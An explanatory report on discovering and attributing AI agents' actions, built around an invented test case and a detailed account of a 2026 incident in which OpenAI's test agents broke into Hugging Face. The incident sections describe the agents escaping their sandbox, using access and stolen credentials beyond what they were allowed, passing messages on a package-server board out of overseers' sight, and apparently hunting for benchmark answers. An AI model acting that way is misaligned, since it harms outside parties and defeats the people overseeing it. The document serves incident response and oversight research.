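# Who holds the logs: discovering and attributing the actions of AI agents

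## What records an agent's action leaves, and who holds them

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, which let it take actions. The model itself only writes text. Software called the harness reads this text, carries out the action it specifies and returns the result to the model, which then writes its next step. A request for an action, such as running a command, fetching a page or using a service, is a tool call. The harness usually also records each run in a transcript, which contains the instructions, the tool calls and their results, and sometimes the chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it acts or answers.

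Agents often act on systems that belong to somebody else, and sometimes do things there that the owner never agreed to. The evidence is then split among several parties. The developer (the organisation that trained the model) and the deployer (the organisation or person that put the agent to work) may each hold a transcript, and in many cases they are the same organisation. The affected party, whose systems or data the agent acted on, has its own server logs, and cloud hosts and other intermediaries hold the rest. How much anyone can find out depends on who has which record, how long they keep it, and whether different parties' records contain any of the same information.

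### One request, from instruction to effect

In an invented case, a developer wants to know whether a new model can do the work of a purchasing clerk, and hires a contractor to write test tasks. In one task, the agent must reserve forty water pumps through the guest form on a parts supplier's website, with the reference KESTREL-4417 in the notes field. The contractor made up the supplier's name and meant the request to reach a mock website inside the sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate the agent from other systems. But a real firm trades under that name, nobody started the mock site, and the sandbox lets web traffic out.

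The model writes a line or two of reasoning, then a tool call containing the name of the web tool, the address and the contents of the form. The harness sends the request, which passes through a gateway as it leaves the sandbox. The gateway adds a line to the egress log, the record of connections that leave a network. The request then crosses the equipment of a cloud host and perhaps of a delivery network in front of the supplier's site. The supplier's server logs the request, stores the reservation and returns a page with a confirmation number, which the harness copies into the transcript as the result of the call. The number of pumps in stock on the supplier's public shop page drops from 52 to 12.

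All this takes perhaps a second, and it can leave eight kinds of record.

| Record | Who holds it | What it shows here | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | Whoever runs the harness (here the developer) | The task, the tool call with the form's contents, the confirmation page, some reasoning | Whether the website was the mock one or a real one |
| Harness log | Same | When each call started and ended, its ID, any errors | Often the purpose of the call |
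| Model provider's call log | The company that hosts the model (here again the developer) | Text into and out of the model, time, session, account | What the tools did outside |
| Sandbox and egress log | Whoever runs the sandbox | A connection to an outside address, its time and size | Usually the contents, which are encrypted, and often which run made the connection |
| Intermediary's log | Cloud host, proxy or delivery network | Which customer used which network address, and when | The instruction, and the contents unless the intermediary decrypts them |
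| Target's server log | The supplier | Time, source address, page requested, the client software's name for itself | Who or what was behind the address |
| Target's identity and application records | The supplier | Guest access, the reservation, the reference, the confirmation number | Whether a person or a program filled in the form |
| Public traces | Anyone who looked at the page or archived it | Forty pumps fewer in stock | The cause |

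The transcript is usually the best record of an agent's actions. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems from the Forensic Analysis of OpenClaw*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) installed OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, on a virtual machine, had it carry out a series of actions, and compared images of the disk before and after each one. The session transcripts were the richest trace. They recorded each tool call with its name, arguments and an ID, and each result with the same ID, the output, an error flag and a timestamp. OpenClaw's runtime logs use the same IDs, so an investigator can check the two sources against each other. If a call appears in the logs but not in the transcript, somebody may have edited the transcript. However, OpenClaw deletes runtime logs older than 24 hours, so an investigator who arrives two days later may have nothing to check the transcript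 against.

OpenClaw's transcript contains whatever reasoning the model's provider sends back. Gruber and Hilgert found that for some leading models, this is a summary together with an encrypted version that the investigator cannot read. The disk also doesn't hold the full text the model was given when it acted. Running the agent again cannot establish what happened, because the same inputs can lead to different tool calls.

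Other harnesses record less. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (2026) examines an incident in GPT-Researcher, an agent application that researches a question and writes up the answer. Its log held the user's task, the research plan, links to the pages it had read and the requests to the model's provider, but not the individual function calls inside the program. The analyst therefore couldn't tell from the log which call had brought in the poisoned content that began the compromise. Analysis of the source code produced 1,895 candidate calls, which would have taken hours to sort through by hand. Systems of several agents have another gap in their records. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) distinguishes a log of one agent's own model and tool calls from a log of the messages and handoffs between agents, which has to be captured separately.

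### Discovery, reconstruction, attribution

Discovery means learning that an action took place. Reconstruction means establishing what the agent did, in what order and with what effect. Attribution means linking the action to an agent run, a model, an operator and a responsible organisation.

In the pump case, the supplier discovers the odd reservation the same afternoon and can reconstruct its own part of the events in an hour, but it may never attribute the reservation. The developer could attribute it in minutes, since the run is in its own files under an engineer's name, but it doesn't know there is anything to attribute.

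*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, uses "attribution" more broadly, to mean assigning causal responsibility for an outcome to the agents whose actions produced it and to the people or organisations behind them. It adds that where many agents interact, a bad outcome may have no single point of failure. That seems right, but attribution in the narrower sense has to come first, because nobody can divide the blame among several agents without knowing whose agents they were.

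Even plain linking has levels, and evidence for one of them may be useless for the next:

- **Agent or human.** The supplier has a filled-in form. Speed or the name of the client software may hint at a program, but a program isn't necessarily an AI agent. It gets worse where an agent borrows an employee's login, since the identity log then shows the employee. Reid and colleagues want agents to have identities of their own for this reason, each with a named owner.
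- **Which model.** A network address doesn't reveal it. The same harness can run different models, and OpenClaw can even change models in the middle of a session, though its transcript notes the change.
- **Which run.** Only the agent's side has session and run numbers.
- **Which operator.** This is the person or account that set the run going, here an engineer at the developer.
- **Which responsible organisation.** The developer ran the test, while the contractor wrote a real firm's name into it. Logs can establish both facts. Which of the two has to pay the supplier is a question about contracts and law.

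Another question on the agent's side is whether a person asked for the action or the agent came up with it. Gruber and Hilgert sort actions into those the user directly instructed, those the agent derived from an ambiguous instruction, those it initiated by itself, and those that cannot be classified. They also found that when OpenClaw starts a helper agent, the helper's transcript labels the first agent's instructions as coming from a "user", so a hasty reader could attribute them to a person.

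### Why neither side can finish alone

The supplier cannot tell from its logs what caused the reservation. They contain the guest reservation, a time, a network address that belongs to a cloud host, and a reference that none of the supplier's staff recognize. The cloud host could identify the customer using that address, but it is unlikely to do so for an unknown caller asking about pumps. Even if it did, the customer would turn out to be a large company with thousands of agent runs that day.

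The developer's records fully show what caused the action, but in them its effect looks like a success. The agent filled in a form and got a confirmation page, which a working mock site would also have returned. The model may even have written in its reasoning that this was a test, and nothing in the transcript contradicts that. The developer's only record that does is the egress log, which shows a connection to an outside address, and a different team usually manages that log.

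Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, call this split the observability gap. In the setting they study, a customer runs the harness on its own machines and a provider runs only the model. The provider sees the model's input and output text and the account that pays for it, but none of the actions, which is even less than the developer sees in the pump case. They note that human attackers create the same difficulty. Investigators can now bridge the gap case by case with platform records, money trails and court orders, but they argue that this approach won't keep up with the number of agents.

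Someone can match the two halves using a shared identifier, a value that occurs in both parties' records. The pump case has two candidates, the reference KESTREL-4417 and the confirmation number. KESTREL-4417 is in the supplier's database and the developer's transcript, but if the developer ran the same task twenty times that afternoon, the reference would be in all twenty transcripts and would identify the task but not the run. The confirmation number is better because the supplier's server generated it once, for one reservation, and returned it to one agent, whose harness copied it into one transcript.

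Timestamps narrow the search if the clocks are comparable. Suppose the supplier's server keeps local time, two hours ahead of the developer's, and runs 100 seconds fast. A request that the harness logged at 14:03:22 then appears in the supplier's log at 16:05:02. Even after correcting for the time zone, a search for the exact second finds nothing. A search of five minutes either side finds the request, along with any other sessions the developer's agents were running at the time. Those extra sessions hardly matter if a confirmation number identifies the request, but they may make the match worthless if the only other link is a shared network address.

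Chocron and colleagues propose creating the identifier deliberately. An authorised body, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team, puts a distinctive string (their example is the reference code RMA-7T4Q19) into content that the agent is going to read. The string enters the model's input and therefore the provider's log. The authority then sends the provider the string and a narrow time window, and the provider searches for the session and the account. In their tests on synthetic conversations, stored web pages and isolated practice servers, such strings gave near-perfect detection when the operator made no effort to evade it. Someone must place the string before the agent reads the page, so the method can't trace an intrusion that has already happened unless the page contained something unique, as the confirmation page did. The provider must also still have the log. If an operator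 runs the model entirely on its own hardware, there is no provider to ask.

Organisations that know they will deal with each other can agree on an identifier in advance. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a sample audit record for a request from one agent to another. It contains a timestamp, the caller's verified identity, the outcome and a correlation ID, which stays with a piece of work through every system it touches. The supplier's guest form had no field for a correlation ID. Reid and colleagues describe the "broken attribution chain" that results when organisations cannot join their records. They propose adding a shared way of checking who stands behind an agent, and a log in which each participant signs its own part. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) has a longer list of what each entry should contain, including the instruction that a human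 approved and the permissions in force at the time of the call, but acknowledges that logs for reconstruction across organisations still need more specification.

Each holder keeps these records only for a limited time, called the retention period, and then deletes them. A match is possible only while both records exist, so the shorter retention period sets the limit. If the developer deletes transcripts after thirty days and the supplier first notices the missing pumps at a stocktaking in week six, the confirmation number can no longer be matched to a transcript. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) warns that even a six-month minimum may run out before anyone recognises a compromise that an attacker planted gradually.

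### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sets out three measures that would give outsiders and regulators a better view of where, why, how and by whom agents are used. It starts from much the same asymmetry. The deployer, defined in the paper as the company that runs an AI system and serves it to users, can generally see everything the agent outputs, while the provider of a tool or website sees only what concerns its own service.

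An agent identifier marks a request as coming from an agent, or from one particular agent. It can be just an extra header on a web request, and it can point to an "agent card" with details such as the agent's purpose and the parties behind it. Someone has to choose which outputs carry the identifier, who may see it and how specific it is. If the request had carried a specific identifier, the supplier would have known whom to call. A bare header is easy to leave off or copy, so there are proposals for agents to sign their requests cryptographically.

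Real-time monitoring means that software watches an agent's activity as it happens and flags or blocks what looks wrong. Chan and colleagues stress that it does not require anyone to store logs, in the way that a messaging service can filter messages without archiving them. Business customers with confidential data like this arrangement. Its weakness is that it catches only what a filter can recognise on the spot, and a polite request for forty pumps gives a filter little to go on. If no log exists either, the supplier's complaint a week later meets a blank. (In practice "no logging" may mean not for long. One provider's version, they note, kept logs for 72 hours.)

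Activity logs, the third measure, make it possible to investigate an agent's actions afterwards. Chan and colleagues note that both the deployer and the tool provider could keep them. The deployer's log may be more useful for understanding how a tool affected the agent's behaviour, while the tool provider's may give more insight into the effects of the tool itself. Chan and colleagues would base the level of detail on the risk, because logs about agents that handle people's affairs are largely logs about those people. Hiding names protects them only partly. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) cites research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from data that organisations had pseudonymised or aggregated.

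The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, has a companion report on agents that divides up responsibility for making them auditable. Developers should build logging that captures inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning, including the plans that the agent rejected. They should also build an interface through which users can inspect what an agent did on their behalf. Deployers should adapt the logging to their circumstances, protect the logs, make them tamper-evident (for instance, with hash chains that reveal later changes) and set up monitoring and alerts on the data. Where several agents work together, whoever operates the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates them, should keep the trail coherent across agents and organisations.

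This split is sensible for a company and its suppliers, but it does little for the parts firm. No orchestration layer connected the developer's sandbox to the firm's website, so no one is responsible for keeping the trail coherent across that boundary. The guidance on auditability gives an affected outsider no task and no way to get access to the records.

### A log that exists and a log that somebody reads

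*Governing AI Agents* (2025) observes that agents, unlike human workers, can automatically produce detailed records of everything they do, but that they also work too fast and at too large a scale for traditional monitoring. Every additional record is one more for somebody to read. Reid and colleagues describe how reviewers come to trust the automated output, or tire of approval requests and begin to grant them without proper checks. This can go on for a long time before any particular failure gets past them. The remedies Reid and colleagues list include limiting each reviewer's workload, handling low-risk actions automatically, and planting known errors in the stream to count how many the reviewers catch.

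Logs can be used to reconstruct an incident even if nobody reads them until afterwards, but discovering the incident requires someone to read them, or at least a rule that raises an alarm. In the pump case, the developer's sandbox was supposed to make no outside connections, but its egress log recorded one. A simple rule that flagged any outside connection would have revealed the mistake within seconds. Without that rule, the log entry goes unnoticed until the supplier works out whom to call, and the developer may have deleted it by then.

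## Hugging Face, July 2026: how the victim and the developer matched their records

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in finding and exploiting software flaws, on GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that only its own staff used. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents left their sandbox through flaws in the server that supplied it with software packages, entered Hugging Face through weaknesses in how it processes uploaded datasets, and then spread using credentials they found. They seem to have been looking for material related to the exercises.

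Hugging Face and OpenAI both investigated, but until 20 July neither knew that the other was looking at the same agents. Both later published long accounts. Akamai notes in *Not the Coyote, but the Road Runner* that this is unusual in the security industry. OpenAI's account, the *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), ends with a table of events timed to the minute.

| 2026 (UTC) | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed | What Hugging Face noticed |
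|---|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left notes for one another on the package server and reached the internet through it | A team saw the notes and some forbidden internet access | Nothing reported |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the package server | An alert about a port sweep; the test went on | Nothing reported |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the package server | An outage, then signs of a compromise | Nothing reported |
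| 8–9 July | Reached the internet again and took over a sandbox hosted elsewhere | Nothing reported | Nothing reported |
| 11–13 July | Worked inside Hugging Face's systems | Nothing reported | The intrusion, which it dates to the week of 13 July |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face's public disclosure; asked, as a customer, about its own data | A customer's inquiry |
| 19 July | Attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure | An alert at 12:03 | Nothing reported |
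| 20 July | | Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | That it had already replaced two of them |

### What Hugging Face found by itself

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion without outside help. The company uses a language model to pick out the events that deserve attention from its security telemetry, the records its machines keep of activity such as logins and connections. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), correlating several of these signals exposed the compromise. One signal alone would probably not have been enough. SANS's *SEC536*, a course page from a security training institute, describes the early probes as low-confidence events that each fell below the threshold for escalation.

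According to OpenAI's table, a Hugging Face machine first returned internal data to an agent at 04:38 on Saturday 11 July, about two days before the week in which Hugging Face says it detected the intrusion. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on "any day of the week", which suggests that the weekend had slowed it down.

In its disclosure of 16 July, Hugging Face stated as fact that the attacker was an autonomous AI agent system. It had seen many thousands of actions from a swarm of short-lived sandboxes, with control channels that moved themselves between public services, and it thought the software looked like a harness for security research. But the model was "still not known". The company considered that it might be a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed, or an open-weight model (one that anyone can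 download and run) without restrictions. Neither was right, and the disclosure didn't mention the possibility that a developer was testing its own unreleased model.

So Hugging Face had identified the attacker as an AI agent, but it could not name the model, the run, the operator or the organisation. It called in forensic specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, thinks the attack would have been an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. For the four days after the disclosure, nothing in Hugging Face's public account ruled out a Chinese company's model.

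### Why hosted models refused to read the evidence

Hugging Face used language models to go through a log of more than 17,000 events, build a timeline, list the credentials the attacker had touched and separate real damage from decoys. It estimates that the work took hours instead of the usual days.

Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models through their providers' online interfaces. Punto Informatico's *Hugging Face*, an Italian news report, names them as Claude Opus and Fable, both made by Anthropic. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests. Asking a model what an attack command did requires pasting in the command, and Hugging Face was pasting in thousands of them, along with working exploit code. The text is the same whether an attacker or an investigator sends it, so the filters could not tell which Hugging Face was. OpenAI, by contrast, had run the agents without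 the filters it uses on its public products.

Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. This also kept the log, which was full of live credentials, off an outside provider's systems.

Hugging Face says this is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models, and that it has reported the problem to the providers. It advises other defenders to choose and vet a model they can run themselves before they need it. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* similarly advises defenders not to assume that their investigation tools will work on real attack material. Running its own model is easier for Hugging Face than for most companies, because running AI models is its business. A parts supplier with one server might have neither the hardware nor anyone who knew how to use it.

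### Where the 17,600 actions came from

On 27 July Hugging Face published its reconstruction, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). The summary, which Schneier quotes at length, gives about 17,600 recovered attacker actions, in some 6,280 groups, between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July. The accompanying animation, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, gives the exact total as 17,613.

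Most of the reconstruction rests on the agents' logs, not on logs from Hugging Face's own servers. The agents had taken over a code sandbox that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left open to the public, and they ran the campaign from there. While Hugging Face was working to stop the intrusion, it retrieved some of the sandbox's logs, which contained shell commands and submissions to an evaluation. Hugging Face then compared these with its own platform logs, from the machines that process datasets and from its programming interface. GLM-5.2 helped here too, by deciphering most of the material that the agents had encrypted.

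The sandbox log records commands as the agent issued them, but a command may fail or never reach the platform. The platform log records what arrived, often without enough context to explain it. Where the two logs agree, an investigator can be fairly sure that the action took place and what it was meant to do.

In the invented pump case, the supplier had only its own evidence. Hugging Face also obtained some of the logs from the agents' side, because the agents had worked from a machine outside OpenAI's control. If they had run everything from inside OpenAI's sandbox, those logs would have been on OpenAI's servers, and Hugging Face wouldn't have known whom to ask for them because it didn't know whose agents they were.

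The number itself needs some care. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the count for each day:

| Date | Recovered actions |
|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 |
| 10 July | 1,135 |
| 11 July | 7,677 |
| 12 July | 3,892 |
| 13 July | 1,130 |

According to OpenAI's table, the agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's production systems on the 11th. The 4,914 actions of the first two days, more than a quarter of the total, were therefore mostly preparation in the outside sandbox. Akamai counts this preparation as part of the intrusion when it describes a two-and-a-half-day intrusion of 17,600 actions. The total may also undercount the actions in the whole campaign, because it covers only what Hugging Face could recover, and the agents had other routes that did not go through the Modal sandbox.

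According to SANS, the responders also had to deal with a lot of irrelevant material in the log, including long passages of the agents talking to themselves and benchmark code that looked like rootkits, a kind of malware that hides its own presence. An agent running a hacking benchmark leaves test material in many places, and an investigator who doesn't know about the benchmark has to work out which attacks were real.

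The sandbox logs did not contain OpenAI's instructions to the agents, so Hugging Face worked out the campaign's purpose largely from its targets, and says that this is an inference. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, whose names and files suggested a connection with ExploitGym and a related benchmark, CyberGym. By 27 July, Hugging Face could also use OpenAI's first public statement. It cites that statement for how the agents left OpenAI's sandbox, so Hugging Face's account of that step is not independent evidence.

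### What OpenAI had seen since May

OpenAI's agents installed software from OpenAI's own copy of Artifactory, a package server made by JFrog. On 12 May an agent in a training run needed a missing file and saved a note on the server asking any other agent to upload it. Other agents found the note and added their own, and the server gradually became a message board. By about 26 May agents were also using the server to reach the internet, and an internal OpenAI team observed both the board and some of the forbidden internet access.

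On the same day, some agents found six Hugging Face user tokens that their owners had accidentally exposed, and used them to create a repository and a small web application on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July intrusion. Hugging Face would have had trouble spotting this activity, since the tokens belonged to real users and its records would presumably attribute the activity to them.

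On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, in which a program tries many network ports to see which respond. The responders did well at first, tracing the sweep to an ExploitGym run and recognising that the agents were using Artifactory both as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run.

Late on 4 July the agents' traffic brought the server down. Responders investigated the next day and found an unauthorised administrator account and plugins that let its user run commands. They took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server was running by 01:16 UTC on 6 July. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog that day and resumed its cyber tests on the 7th, and agents were on the internet again at 00:06 on the 8th.

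Acting on these early signals could have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion, and OpenAI concedes that some of them could have triggered an earlier response. Each time, the staff seem to have treated the matter as a fault in their own systems and repaired the server. The people who led incident detection and response did not realize that there was a message board or understand why it mattered, although one team had seen it in May and the responders of 27 June had described it.

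The period from 8 to 13 July is harder to excuse, because OpenAI reports no alert from those days even though evidence was accumulating on its own server. At 05:04 on 11 July, 26 minutes after the first data left Hugging Face, an agent posted Hugging Face's production credentials to the message board. The credentials were on OpenAI's machine for nine days before its staff learned, by another route, that the agents had taken any.

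The network records probably didn't help much either. Artifactory's job was to fetch things from outside, so an outgoing connection from it was not unusual. Until early July, many runs also logged in to it with a shared credential, so an investigator could not identify the responsible run from the login alone. The agents usually reached Hugging Face through the Modal sandbox or a public web service, so neither end of the route would have been obvious from the other.

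OpenAI had software that read models' chains of thought for signs of trouble, but it had focused this monitoring on its internal coding agents and less on research runs like these. It now claims that its current monitor would have caught the activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but OpenAI is judging the monitor on an incident whose details it already knows. An alert also might not have stopped the activity. On 27 June, an alert went off and people found the cause, but the run continued. OpenAI's new rules try to address this by expecting teams to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

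### The call of 17 July and the alert of 19 July

The day after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, OpenAI got in touch as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. The question was sensible but unproductive, because the answer had nothing to do with what OpenAI's agents had been doing.

Hugging Face's post gave no hostname, network address or account name that readers could have looked up in their own logs. It described a swarm of agents in short-lived sandboxes on what looked like a security-research harness. Someone who had spent the fifth of July cleaning up after ExploitGym might have found this familiar, but they would have had to guess at the connection. With a list of identifiers, they could have searched their logs instead. Victims have reasons to withhold such lists, including the risk of exposing live secrets or warning the attacker. In this case a list, even one sent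 privately to the big model developers, might have saved three or four days.

The alert that finally prompted OpenAI to act came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, when a monitoring tool detected unusual calls to an identity service from roles that belonged to Artifactory. Agents were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. Some of them ran on a different unreleased model, which had found keys and code left over from the earlier activity. OpenAI says these attacks were not part of the chain of events that led to Hugging Face. Its responders began stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37, still unaware of the connection to Hugging Face.

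### How the records met on 20 July

The link took several steps:

1. While investigating the alert, OpenAI found that an earlier ExploitGym run had involved a file stored publicly at another company. OpenAI withholds the name and calls it Organization 1.
2. Analysis of the file led to one account there. It belonged to an outside user whose password had leaked, and the agents had used it from 9 to 13 July as a place to keep their tools and loot.
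3. Among the files preserved from the account were Hugging Face credentials. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face so that it could rotate them, which means replacing them so that the old ones stop working.
4. Hugging Face replied that it had already rotated two of them, in its response to the intrusion it had disclosed on the 16th.
5. It also reported that the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same Organization 1 account had turned up in its own investigation.

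Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls the fourth step his favourite detail. In that step, OpenAI phoned Hugging Face to warn it about a theft and learned that the warning was about OpenAI's own agents.

The two credentials worked as a shared identifier, like the confirmation number in the pump case. But a credential is weaker evidence than a confirmation number because more than one party can steal it. The agents kept some of what they stole in public places where anyone could have taken it, so someone else might have had the same credentials. OpenAI concluded from this step only that the two companies were possibly investigating the same incident.

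The fifth step made the case much stronger. The Organization 1 account's password had also leaked, so other people could have been using the account, but they were unlikely to hold these credentials too. The hostname pointed directly to OpenAI. On its own, it might have meant that somebody was attacking OpenAI too, but together with the other evidence and OpenAI's own evidence that its agents had used the account, it made another explanation unlikely.

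Hugging Face therefore held all three identifiers: the credentials, the account and the hostname. It might have been able to contact OpenAI first, depending on when it found the hostname and whether an outsider would have recognised it as OpenAI's. OpenAI's report doesn't settle either point. There was no procedure for comparing the two sets of records, so the match depended on an unrelated alert and on OpenAI's decision to warn another company about some stolen credentials.

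The match identified the organisation and the test, but not which runs were involved or which model had done what. OpenAI had to use its own records to determine that. It found that the internal research model had carried out most of the intrusion and GPT-5.6 Sol a smaller part. For example, one GPT-5.6 agent had repeated another agent's exploit and run code on a Hugging Face machine, and another had read ten protected rows of an evaluation dataset. Hugging Face could hardly have told the two models' actions apart, since their commands came through the same channels. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt later worked on OpenAI's premises to examine the agents' behaviour (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

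OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July. By then, ten days had passed since the agents got in. The incident also affected others, including the Modal customer and the owner of the Organization 1 account. According to Punto Informatico, OpenAI counted four compromised accounts at four services.

### What a third company collected from public pages

HiddenLayer, an AI security company with no connection to the victim or the developer, had a copy of some of the evidence. According to its paper *Dead Drops in Public* (2026), the agents used public Hugging Face repositories as dead drops, places where one party leaves things for another to pick up. HiddenLayer's monitoring software came across two of these during the incident, automatically catalogued 544 objects in them and retrieved 510. Hugging Face had also sent the files to VirusTotal, a malware scanning service, where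 researchers with a subscription can still get them.

The uploads run from 17:01:52 UTC on 11 July to 01:38:36 on 12 July, a span of eight hours and 36 minutes, or about 8 percent of the campaign. The agents were extending their access during those hours. The files include the source code of the agents' tools, the output of commands, and stolen documents, and HiddenLayer could follow parts of the operation command by command.

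One listing contained five files from an earlier security evaluation of an AI agent, which the agents had copied from Hugging Face's systems. They included the grader's feedback, the earlier agent's strategy notes and the raw transcript of its session. This fits the theory that the agents were looking for help with their test. But HiddenLayer also found tools for searching disk backups and for trying to get into a database, which aren't needed to find test answers. It writes that nothing in the files distinguished this toolkit from that of an attacker with much broader aims.

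The repositories also contained a working cloud credential. The agents uploaded it two or three hours after it was issued, and it stayed valid until 00:13 the next morning. For several hours, anyone who found it could have used it to get into Hugging Face's systems, and would have looked much like the first intruder.

HiddenLayer's monitoring collected files from part of a major intrusion while it was under way, but the files did not show whose agents had made them. HiddenLayer published its analysis on 31 July, after both companies had published their accounts, and it relies on those accounts for the identity of the models and the method of entry. The files contain no trace of the initial entry, and many are encrypted. HiddenLayer acknowledges that examining files cannot independently prove where they came from.

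### Where the accounts differ

The accounts disagree about when the agents took over the Modal sandbox. Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026), which follows Hugging Face's timeline, puts the first confirmed commands there at 04:01 UTC on 9 July, when the agents already had full control of the machine. OpenAI puts the first command at 08:30 and full control at 11:34. Most likely, each side gives the earliest event it could confirm from its own records. Hugging Face had logs from the sandbox itself, so its time is probably more accurate. OpenAI's table also gives the earlier time some support, since it shows that an agent posted complete instructions for taking over the sandbox at 03:32, five hours before the first command OpenAI confirmed.

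They also differ on how many attackers there were. Hugging Face's first disclosure described a swarm, but its timeline refers to "the agent" throughout, as does HiddenLayer. To HiddenLayer, the files looked like the work of a very capable actor with hardly any memory, which wrote the same login routine at least three times and guessed at filenames it could have looked up. Many agents with no shared memory can leave the same traces, and one of the explanations HiddenLayer suggested was that many copies of a model were running in parallel. OpenAI's records show that this was at least partly right. Agents in separate test runs were repeating one another's work and exchanging results on the message board.

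The two companies are probably describing the same damage. Hugging Face says the affected customer content was limited to five datasets. OpenAI lists rows from private datasets and two private CyberGym files, of 16 and 731 megabytes, all of which could belong to those five. It also lists four private repositories of Hugging Face's own code. The press has been less careful. Shivam reports in *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face* that the five datasets held the ExploitGym solutions, but Hugging Face had written only that the datasets' names and files suggested a connection.

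The sources differ on smaller points about OpenAI's side. Willison, working from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, lists its first contact with Hugging Face under 16 July, but the date is 17 July in the technical report. He also writes that OpenAI deleted the agents' messages after the outage of 4 July, whereas according to the report it preserved the old server's storage. This second discrepancy matters more because the messages were evidence. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI took the board out of service and kept a copy. That would be consistent with OpenAI's table, which includes files that agents wrote to the old server as early as 20 April.

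The largest disagreement is about the agents' motive. *Deviant Machines* (2026) notes that this is still disputed, although everyone now accepts whose agents they were. Hugging Face believes they wanted to steal the solutions, and OpenAI's technical report also describes them as looking for answers online. But *Deviant Machines* also cites OpenAI's finding that most of the agents already had the correct answer and wrongly believed the grader would check how they had got it as well. A log of commands looks much the same in either case. Telling the two motives apart requires reading the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI had those transcripts.

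## METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI: what outside investigators could establish

In late July and August 2026, OpenAI let three outsiders read those transcripts. Two of them, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, work for METR, a nonprofit that tests what advanced AI systems can do and whether they could cause a catastrophe. The third, Ryan Greenblatt, is the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, and took part under contract to METR. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), their 91-page analysis came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's 37-page report.

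OpenAI voluntarily gave the investigators the records they used, and Platformer points out that nothing required the company to make so much detail public either. The investigators' conclusions therefore depended on what OpenAI would agree to and on how good those records were.

### The terms of access

Wijk and colleagues report that they agreed on seven questions with OpenAI on 29 July: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they worked together, and whether ExploitGym contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI proposed the last question and set the date range, 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the transcripts it supplied came from 7 July or later.

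These terms left out the message boards of May and early June, the agents' attacks on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, the full extent of the damage, and OpenAI's handling of its alerts. The investigation therefore can't settle whether OpenAI should have noticed sooner. The investigators didn't see OpenAI's report before it came out, and their job didn't include checking its claims.

The investigators had planned two days on site but spent six, because OpenAI invited them back twice. They talked in some depth with nine researchers. They could ask for datasets but could not search OpenAI's infrastructure. They also could not run the internal research model, which accounted for about 95 percent of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and told them that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

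OpenAI had the right to redact anything that was not already public. The investigators' private report to the company contained more than 100 verbatim snippets of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of them in the public version, so some of the others are paraphrased there. OpenAI also commented on structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators made changes in response. The investigators took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000.

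The investigators state at the front of the public report that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it. Readers have to trust the investigators on this, but that is still better than having to trust OpenAI, because the investigators had seen the unredacted material and could have refused to make the statement.

### A copy of the message board and 1,300 transcripts

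The agents' main message board was in one part of the cache on OpenAI's package server. OpenAI copied this part on 20 July. It held about 20 million files and directories. About 1.2 million of them had names starting with "zz", a prefix the agents used so that their messages would come first in a listing. Most of these entries were fragments of files, because agents had to cut each file they shared into hundreds or thousands of pieces small enough to fit in an entry. Reassembled, the entries came to about 6,000 files and 63,000 other messages. Roughly 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

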